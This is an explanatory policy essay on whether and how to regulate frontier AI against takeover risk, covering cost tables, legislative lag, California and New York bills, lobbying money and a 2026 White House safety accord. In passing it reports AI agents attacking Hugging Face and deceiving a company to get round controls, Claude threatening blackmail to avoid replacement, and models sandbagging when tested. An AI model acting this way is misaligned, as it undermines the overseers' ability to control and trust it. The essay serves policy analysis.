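| 2% | 6.0 | 6.1 | 33.0 | No law |
| 10% | 30.0 | 29.6 | 45.0 | Light law |
| 40% | 120.0 | 117.8 | 90.0 | Strict law |

The light law becomes worthwhile when the probability of early danger reaches about 3%, and the strict law becomes the better choice above about 21%. Two legislators who agree about every cost can therefore vote differently if they disagree about that probability. The undecided legislator's 15% is only the chance that AI will be capable of doing the damage. If she thinks half of such systems would actually do it, her figure falls to 7.5%, and the light law is still the better choice.

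Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the first column. They call estimating the probability of such risks "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates (*AI Snake Oil*, reproduced in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*). They are right that nobody can tell 8% from 12%, but the example only requires judging whether the chance is above 3% or above 21%. A legislator who refuses to make that judgment and passes nothing has acted as if the chance were below 3%.

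The damage figure is a bigger weakness. If human extinction replaces the $300 billion as the damage, almost any strict law looks worthwhile at almost any probability, so the calculation no longer helps anyone choose. A strict law might also do harm, for instance by helping China catch up. Anyone who expects this should lower their estimate of the share of damage the law prevents, perhaps below zero.

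### How long laws take

In the example, a law takes effect on the day the legislature starts considering it. Real laws take much longer, and waiting for better evidence makes sense only if there will still be time to act on it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) began as a bill on 7 January 2025 and became law less than nine months later, on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's AI Act took longer, entering into force more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Its duties apply in stages, which the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out. The last two columns of the table give the latest month in which a legislature working at the same speed could start and still be in time, if the danger arrives in two years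 or in twenty.

| Rule | Proposed | Applies from | Time taken | Latest start, danger in December 2028 | Latest start, danger in December 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | December 2027 | December 2045 |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | September 2024 | September 2042 |
| AI Act, enforcement of those duties | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | September 2023 | September 2041 |
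| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | May 2022 | May 2040 |

If the danger is twenty years away, even the slowest of these processes could wait until 2040 to begin. If it is two years away, a legislature working at the EU's speed is already too late, while one working at California's speed would finish with a year to spare. For the undecided legislator, the chance that the danger arrives during the lag is 5% at California's speed and about 26% if the lag is as long as the EU took to begin enforcement.

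California gave up stricter rules to get a law quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the state's first attempt the year before, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a stricter version. Counting from the start of that first attempt, the law took nearly two years. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that the final law also leaves out a "kill switch" and third-party audits, which earlier proposals would have included. An earlier draft of SB 53 did require independent audits, according to the bill text at CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but only from January 2030, which is later than most of the developers expect the event they warn about.

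The EU's rules for high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring and credit assessment, show how a law can be delayed even after it has passed. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, the Commission asked two standards bodies in May 2023 to write the technical details. They missed their August 2025 deadline, so companies could not be sure what compliance required. National Law Review reports that the amendment moving these duties from 2 August 2026 to December 2027 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply.

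The postponement matters less for takeover risk because the duties on general-purpose models went ahead. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include models escaping human control. But the Commission says research and development before a model's release is exempt. This exemption could cover cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test.

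### How much evidence to demand

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (September 2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". The 17 scholars, who included Narayanan, feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

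They recommended research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also wanted more transparency from developers and an early warning system that combines laboratory tests with monitoring of real use. Their best idea was a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses in advance. People who disagree about whether a condition will occur could still agree on how to respond if it does. A legislature that had adopted such a blueprint in 2024 might have known how to respond to the Hugging Face attack on the day OpenAI disclosed it.

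Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard of evidence makes the missing evidence harder to get. Companies hold much of it and choose what to release. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. A record without disasters can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Casper and colleagues therefore call the need to understand AI's risks better "a reason to pass regulation".

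Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including a register of frontier systems, outside risk assessments and documented shutdown procedures. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine of these as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

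They also compare calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and point out that five of the 17 scholars had business affiliations that the text did not disclose. The comparison is only partly fair. As AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* observes, some AI company leaders themselves draw attention to the risks, which tobacco companies did not do. But companies that warn of danger can still control which details they release, as Anthropic did when it cut evidence from METR's October report. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related problem, information capture, in which regulated companies gain control over decisions through the volume and complexity of what they submit.

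The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests, since both want more disclosure. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, a later article by Bommasani and others urges policymakers to help scientists reach a consensus rather than just wait for one. The groups still disagree about thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence for the computing-power thresholds that existing rules use to decide which models to cover, and want more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues answer that a badly chosen threshold in a registration rule means unnecessary paperwork for some companies. That is a good answer for registration but not for a rule that can stop a training run. Neither group says what to do if only a catastrophe could provide evidence that meets a high standard.

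### Rules for people who disagree about the date

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan responded to the employees' July statement by proposing measures that a government should not much regret if the warnings prove false. Several policy designs share this aim, but they differ in what they would achieve if the warnings were true.

Disclosure rules could come first. Almost everyone in this debate could accept them, though campaigners for a halt would see them as only a start. If the warnings are false, the rules will only have given companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars some extra paperwork. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents, and send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. It also protects whistleblowers. Anthropic's June proposal would add a risk report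 at least every six months and a 15-day deadline for reporting serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

If the warnings are true, the reports may come too late. The attack on Hugging Face was over within days, so a report that met the 15-day deadline could still have come after it ended. A disclosure law also gives officials no power to stop what the reports describe.

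A legislature can pass a strict rule now that applies only once a model reaches a set level of measured capability. The trigger might be agents that can copy themselves onto new machines in a closed network and keep their access while defenders try to remove them. People who expect this in 2045 and people who expect it next summer can vote for the same text. Even Huang's remark that laboratories should shut down if they cannot contain their experiments amounts to a conditional rule of this kind. If the warnings are false, the main burden is testing, plus the occasional false alarm.

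The AI Act already has a cruder trigger, which presumes systemic risk in any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. The Commission can change this number, add models that fall below it, and exempt developers whose models are not among the most advanced. Inspectors can measure computing power fairly easily, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A capability test measures danger more directly, but a model that detects the test may perform below its ability. Companies would also dispute borderline results, which would delay the rule. The law could reduce this delay by applying the duty unless the company shows that its model is below the level. Anthropic's abandoned pledge to halt development suggests that companies should not be able to rewrite the trigger themselves.

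A law can be written to lapse after three years unless the legislature renews it. Expiry dates should appeal to people who fear hasty rules, because they lower what Collingridge called the control cost. Nobody has to assemble a majority to repeal a rule that didn't work. The strict law in the example costs $10 billion a year, or $200 billion over twenty years. That is more than the $150 billion of damage it could prevent, so as protection against that one botnet it would not be worth passing, however likely the botnet was. Limited to three years, the law would cost $30 billion and be worth considering. Some of the law's effects would outlast it, though, since a start-up that closes in 2028 will not reopen in 2030.

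If the warnings are true but the date is slightly wrong, giving a law an expiry date could be disastrous. A three-year law passed in 2027 would lapse in 2030, possibly just before it was needed, and three years without a disaster would make renewal hard to argue for, even if the law had prevented one. Companies might also wait for the law to lapse. A legislature could instead end the law when an independent body finds that the risk is low, but sceptics would trust this less because the body might never make that finding.

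Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company, and many critics of the companies could agree if a public agency paid the evaluators. Evaluators address the lack of knowledge directly, because they can see a problem before the company decides whether to publish it. If five companies each hosted 20 evaluators who cost $400,000 a year apiece, the total would be $40 million a year, a small amount for this industry. Companies would also worry about leaked secrets.

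The law determines what evaluators can do next. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposed federal framework could not block a model's deployment, but the government could under Anthropic's. Without the power to stop a test, an evaluator at OpenAI in June might only have recorded the decision to let the agents continue.

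A speed limit, meaning a compulsory wait before a company uses a new model to build the next, is the only one of these designs that adds time directly, and it is the hardest to agree on. Sceptics would see it as an obstacle to progress. If they are right, it would delay useful products for no benefit with every generation of models. Campaigners for a halt think the proposed waits are much too short. Häggström supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the take-off of self-improvement and the capabilities he fears. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days would then add 12 weeks in total, and Amodei's 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

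Even these figures are probably too generous, because a company could continue its research with older models while it waited. Waiting is also of little use unless somebody examines the new model in the meantime, so a speed limit works best with evaluators already in place.

The slowest part of all these designs is setting them up. Europe's standards bodies had more than two years and still missed their deadline. A legislature that cannot agree on a date could create the agency, hire its staff and write the tests now, but leave the speed limit and the power to block models inactive until a trigger is met. The public will have paid for an agency with little to do if the warnings are false. The agency would also rely on its tests to decide when to act, and if the warnings are true, models may have learned to recognise when they are being tested.

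## How the warnings were used in American law-making, 2023 to mid-2026

American legislators have been voting on rules like these since 2024. The developers' warnings helped put AI on the legislative agenda, but once there was a bill to support or oppose, the developers said very little about losing control of their systems.

### What Altman and Amodei told the Senate

When Sam Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded him that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, but suggested that he might have meant its effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his reply. Later in the hearing he said his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world", according to Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI*. He proposed a new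 agency to license the development of large models, and independent audits and tests. The article described this as a smart manoeuvre, because a company that expects regulation may as well help to shape it. Two weeks later Altman signed the one-sentence statement on extinction.

Amodei was more explicit before the same committee on 25 July. The Washington Times (2023) reported him saying that AI posed an existential risk in the long term but that the spread of knowledge about biological weapons might come sooner. According to the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, he saw "a substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before companies could release them. In June 2026, with that period almost over,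 Amodei wrote only that biological risks might soon follow, so by his own account the forecast was somewhat early.

Congress created neither the licensing agency nor the tests. That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline of a licensing law, but it never came to a vote.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The database AGORA reproduces the bill in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft, and be able to shut it down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", and from 2026 would have had to hire an outside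 auditor every year.

Critical harm included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, caused by a model acting with limited human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Amodei's botnet would easily have qualified as a cause of such harm. But legislators justified the bill by citing weapons of mass destruction and hacking, and most of its supporters also focused on misuse.

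Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two other professors came closest to a takeover warning in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They wrote that autonomous agents would add to the danger as these became more capable than people, and they saw "a real possibility" that some catastrophic risks would emerge "within years, rather than decades". Some AI investors had dismissed such scenarios as science fiction, and the professors replied that companies that believed this should not mind being accountable for preventing them. This reply is clever but incomplete, because a company that sees no danger still has to pay for the audits.

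Employees of the frontier companies also backed the bill. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks". They gave biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure as examples, and thought it feasible for companies to test for such harms.

Opponents discussed extinction in order to dismiss it. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models pose no existential threat. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, argued more carefully in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. She also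 objected that the tests developers would need did not exist yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements "premature".

Lofgren also feared that nobody would build a business on a model whose developer could switch it off. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that developers needed a shutdown switch only for models they controlled themselves. Customers of those models already depend on the developer to keep them running. Her worry about liability for open models was harder to answer, because a developer could be responsible for what strangers did with a model it had released.

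### Two letters on the same day

In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It objected above all to a new state agency that would issue detailed guidance, and to penalties for breaking the rules before any harm had occurred. Wiener then removed the agency, narrowed the penalties, and dropped a provision that could have made false statements perjury. On 21 August Anthropic and OpenAI each sent California officials a letter about the bill. Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

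Anthropic called the remaining burden feasible for companies like itself, but disliked parts of the audit system and the attorney general's power to act before harm had occurred. It also considered the incident-reporting deadlines too short, and the whistleblower protections too broad and open to abuse. It justified the bill by citing the danger of cyber and biological misuse, which it said might come in as little as one to three years, and did not mention losing control of AI.

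OpenAI (2024) opposed SB 1047 outright. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security and competition with China, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. He listed three federal bills that OpenAI supported. One backed a safety institute, and the other two concerned research access and education. None would have created the licensing agency Altman had requested 15 months earlier. Kwon didn't mention loss of control either.

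Wiener answered that OpenAI did not "criticise a single provision" of the bill, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. Daniel Kokotajlo and another former OpenAI researcher criticised the company's position in a letter covered by DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). OpenAI's position was not strictly inconsistent, because Altman had asked for a *federal* agency. But Congress was not about to create one, so in practice OpenAI's preference meant that no agency would license anyone.

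Google and Meta also sent Wiener objections, according to ThePrint. Elon Musk of xAI supported the bill. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the amended version 30 to 9, as Bustamante records.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that there was a problem to solve and wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of those large models. Covering only expensive models also protected start-ups from the bill. Some critics feared that incumbents would use safety law to crush small rivals, but Newsom rejected this bill partly because it left small developers out.

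### Ten years without state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal safety rules in their place. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 to require licences for powerful AI, but earlier in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before companies released it would be disastrous for America's lead.

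Supporters of the moratorium mostly argued that fifty sets of state rules would burden companies and help China. Amodei opposed it in a newspaper essay in June. The essay opened with a test in which Claude had threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Amodei thought ten years was far too long to stop states from regulating AI, because AI might change the world fundamentally within two. He proposed a national disclosure standard instead.

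This was an unusually direct use of a short timeline in a legislative fight. The argument is good even for people who doubt the timeline, because a ten-year ban on rules is reasonable only if one is fairly confident that nobody will need them. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the budget without noticing the clause, made a similar point when she turned against the clause, saying that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years.

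On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Warnings of an AI takeover probably had little to do with the size of that majority. Many senators wanted to protect state laws on child safety and on the imitation of artists' voices, and governors of both parties objected to losing their powers.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach, and in 2025 Wiener based a narrower bill on their report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch". The bill requires disclosure but lets developers decide what their safety measures contain.

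The committee's staff made more use of the developers' warnings than the developers themselves did. They noted Altman's view that human-level AI might be "a few thousand days" away and Amodei's that it might come sooner, and cited *AI 2027* in a footnote. They quoted the statement on extinction and described tests in which models had deceived people or tried to avoid being replaced. They also acknowledged that experts disagree considerably about rogue AI and that the evidence was still limited. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cases where a model evades its developer's control and so contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

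Anthropic supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta did not register a position with the committee. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking that companies meeting certain federal or European commitments be treated as complying with California's rules. In its letter, Anthropic again wrote of catastrophic risk in general terms, without mentioning takeover. It said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow".

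Legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They removed the audits planned for 2030 and the protections for contractors who report dangers, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made companies' assessments of the models they use internally confidential. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million.

One amendment that matters particularly for takeover risk makes loss of control a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so under the amended text OpenAI would have had to report a similar attack only if its agents had also deceived the company to get round its controls in a way that clearly raised catastrophic risk. California could therefore miss the early, harmless failures that would show legislators whether the warnings were coming true.

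State assembly member Alex Bores helped write New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which began as a stricter measure. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Investors at Andreessen Horowitz attacked it as another harmful state law. Jack Clark of Anthropic also criticised it publicly, saying that it was too broad and might endanger smaller companies, although it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

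| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | Yes | No |
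| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute; 30% for repeat offences | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million for repeat offences | $1 million; $3 million for repeat offences |
| Result | Vetoed, September 2024 | Law, September 2025 | Amended before taking effect | Law, December 2025 |

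For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the first fine under SB 1047 could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. But SB 1047's fines were for harm or imminent danger, while SB 53's are mainly for failing to publish, report or follow a safety plan. Even so, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company subject to all of SB 53's duties.

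### Washington tries again

In late 2025, supporters of preemption in Congress tried to add it to the annual defence bill but lacked the votes. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome rules. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering two months earlier, was one of the order's main advocates. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override many state AI laws, but Congress had not done so by mid-year.

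The states kept legislating. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois transparency bill, SB 315. He did not mention Clark's earlier criticism of RAISE.

The table gives the positions of the main companies, and of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many smaller ones.

| | SB 1047 | Moratorium and preemption | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
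| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then cautiously favourable | Opposed the moratorium; wanted a federal disclosure standard | Supported | Criticised by Clark in June 2025; supported by December |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Wanted federal policy to override state laws | None registered; wanted other commitments to count | Supported by December |
| Google and Meta | Objected | Wanted federal policy to override state laws | None registered; a trade group they belong to sought amendments | Trade groups opposed it |
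| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Supported | Criticised | Opposed |

### Money for and against Alex Bores

By the time Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the argument had moved into election campaigns. Each side now has a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Its parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

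| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by the network's own count | $125 million in the second half of 2025 | More than $80 million by June 2026 |
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman; Joe Lonsdale; Ron Conway; the AI company Perplexity | Anthropic, $20 million in February 2026; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on races | $37.6 million | $23.3 million |

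The fundraising totals come from NOTUS and from Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and include money that the public cannot trace. Official filings showed only $50.8 million for Leading the Future's super PACs in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The spending figures come from the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed and may miss some late spending. After the November elections, the same tracker put the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Leading the Future had just over $20 million left.

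The most expensive fight was over Bores, who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found that spending on his race made up about two-fifths of everything the two networks spent on primaries. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore didn't gain a friendlier member of Congress, but it did show other legislators that writing an AI law could bring an expensive campaign against them.

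Both sides have hidden some of their money. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. Public First Action has named only Anthropic among its large donors. Sledge also reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

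The companies' own spending on federal lobbying is much smaller but has grown quickly. OpenAI's rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, the year of SB 1047, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta, which lobbies on many other subjects, spent about $24 million in 2024.

### Did the warnings buy protection from competitors?

None of these state laws does much to keep small rivals out. SB 1047 exempted anyone who trained models for less than $100 million. The final versions of SB 53 and the RAISE Act reserve their main duties for companies with revenue of more than $500 million, a threshold that almost no start-up meets. Anthropic praised these exemptions in its letters on both California bills.

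Opponents of SB 53 wanted to regulate small developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, one of which has Google and Meta as members, argued that the law should depend on a model's risk and not on its developer's size. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with few resources. They may have been right that small developers could create danger. But large companies would benefit more from a rule that covered small developers than from one that exempted them, so on this point it is more natural to suspect regulatory capture by the companies that called for restraint in regulation.

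Regulatory capture can also produce weak rules that serve an industry, and the record fits that kind of capture better. Between SB 1047 and the final RAISE Act, legislators gave up compulsory audits, shutdown switches, bans on releasing dangerous models and most of the fines. Newsom gave his own reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and his experts recommended a focus on transparency, so the industry did not cause all of this. But according to the committee's analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns.

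Anthropic's record is mixed. It backed laws that bind it and spent money to help candidates who wanted more of them. But its support for SB 53 is weak evidence that it believes its warnings, because it already did most of what the law requires. SB 1047 would have burdened it more by increasing its liability for catastrophes. Anthropic asked that the bill allow less enforcement before harm occurs, got much of what it wanted, and still would not endorse it without reservations.

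Amodei's objection to detailed early rules applies to the original SB 1047, which would have had an agency issue guidance. It hardly applies to the amended bill, since Anthropic wrote in its own letter that companies could decide the details of their safety protocols. Anthropic also predicted in the letter that stricter, more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, so Amodei's position was not new when he asked for compulsory testing and a power to block releases 22 months later. In 2023 he had also called for tests before release, which makes the years when Anthropic asked only for transparency look like a concession to what seemed politically possible, and he describes them that way.

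OpenAI's words and actions are harder to reconcile. Altman asked for licences when no bill proposed them. The company then opposed a milder bill that was close to passing, and Altman later told the Senate that requiring approval would be disastrous. OpenAI eventually supported the RAISE Act, but only once Hochul had agreed to weaken it. Meanwhile its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the campaign against one of the act's sponsors. He gave his own money, not the company's, and executives may disagree with one another. But legislators who had used OpenAI's warnings to predict how it would treat an actual bill would have been wrong in 2024 and only partly right in 2025.

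## What governments did after the warnings of September 2026

On Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei published his essay, President Trump answered it in a series of posts. He wrote that AI taking over the world "is a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, he telephoned Jensen Huang while Huang was being interviewed on stage, and assured the audience over the speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over", Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster*.

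Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". His own explanation was a conspiracy, and he accused Democrats of stoking the panic. But if strict rules would ruin the companies, executives who ask for them are speaking against their own interest, which is usually a reason to believe them. Trump's adviser David Sacks avoids this difficulty by assuming that the rules would profit Anthropic, which contradicts Trump's claim that they would bankrupt the industry.

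The September warnings may not have caused everything governments did that autumn. To judge their influence, it helps to check whether officials had already started before 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and what reasons they gave for acting.

Although Trump called the danger imaginary, the federal government was already doing more, by the first of those checks, than his posts implied. An executive order of 2 June had led to a voluntary framework under which officials review frontier systems. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published on 9 September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Trump to make that framework public and objected to a confidential process. ABC News reported that a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tests some companies' models. The government had also briefly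 banned one model. On 14 September, Trump boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a safety agreement at the White House. It is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but most people know it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. Altman, who was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day, did not sign.

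The text is a single page, plus signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. "Robust internal controls" that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. These should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
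2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working, and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

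Under the third layer, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company chooses to read 1% of its agents' transcripts, the auditor meets this standard by confirming that it reads 1%, even if 1% is far too little. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June despite a security alert, the controls had operated as intended and the weak point was the staff's decision. Amodei's November outline would also have evaluators judge whether the controls are adequate. The accord also lets each company choose its own auditor, an arrangement Karpf compared to Enron's.

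None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train new models. The accord therefore resembles a voluntary version of Amodei's first step, with very little of the coordination in his second and none of the diplomacy in his third.

Companies face no penalty for ignoring the White House's AI safety accord, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission is odd, because the FTC can pursue companies that deceive their customers and has often done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. If it were willing, it might be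 able to treat broken safety promises the same way, so the accord could be slightly more enforceable than its signatories suppose.

People who welcomed the accord disagreed about whether it replaces a law. The table compares their readings with those of its critics. It draws on Duball; Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026); Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute; and Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

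| Who | Reading of the accord | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | "Morally binding", and comparable to a constitution | Basu |
| Sacks | The companies are "accepting responsibility" for safety | Basu |
| Huang | Safety and innovation do not conflict | Duball |
| Zuckerberg | "This is a start" | Duball |
| Amodei | Only "a start"; ways to address the risks are still under discussion | Basu, Duball |
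| Juan Londoño, Cato Institute | In many ways a positive step, with questions left open | Londono |
| Alex Pascal, Berkman Klein Center at Harvard | Only liability, regulation and an end to the race will reduce the harm | Duball |
| Critics of self-policing | "As dangerous as it is absurd" | Common Dreams |

Amodei regards the industry accord as a first step, while Sacks thinks it shows that the companies can look after safety themselves. Vice President JD Vance took a similar line to Sacks, praising the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

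The warnings probably caused the meeting on the accord, or at least brought it forward, since six rival executives were unlikely to meet in September if several of them had not just asked to slow down. But the accord's voluntary form was already the administration's policy in June. The most specific phrase in the text, about models that hack in unintended ways, follows what Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed about their own tests, as Mascellino notes. The incidents in those tests therefore seem to have shaped the wording more than the forecasts did.

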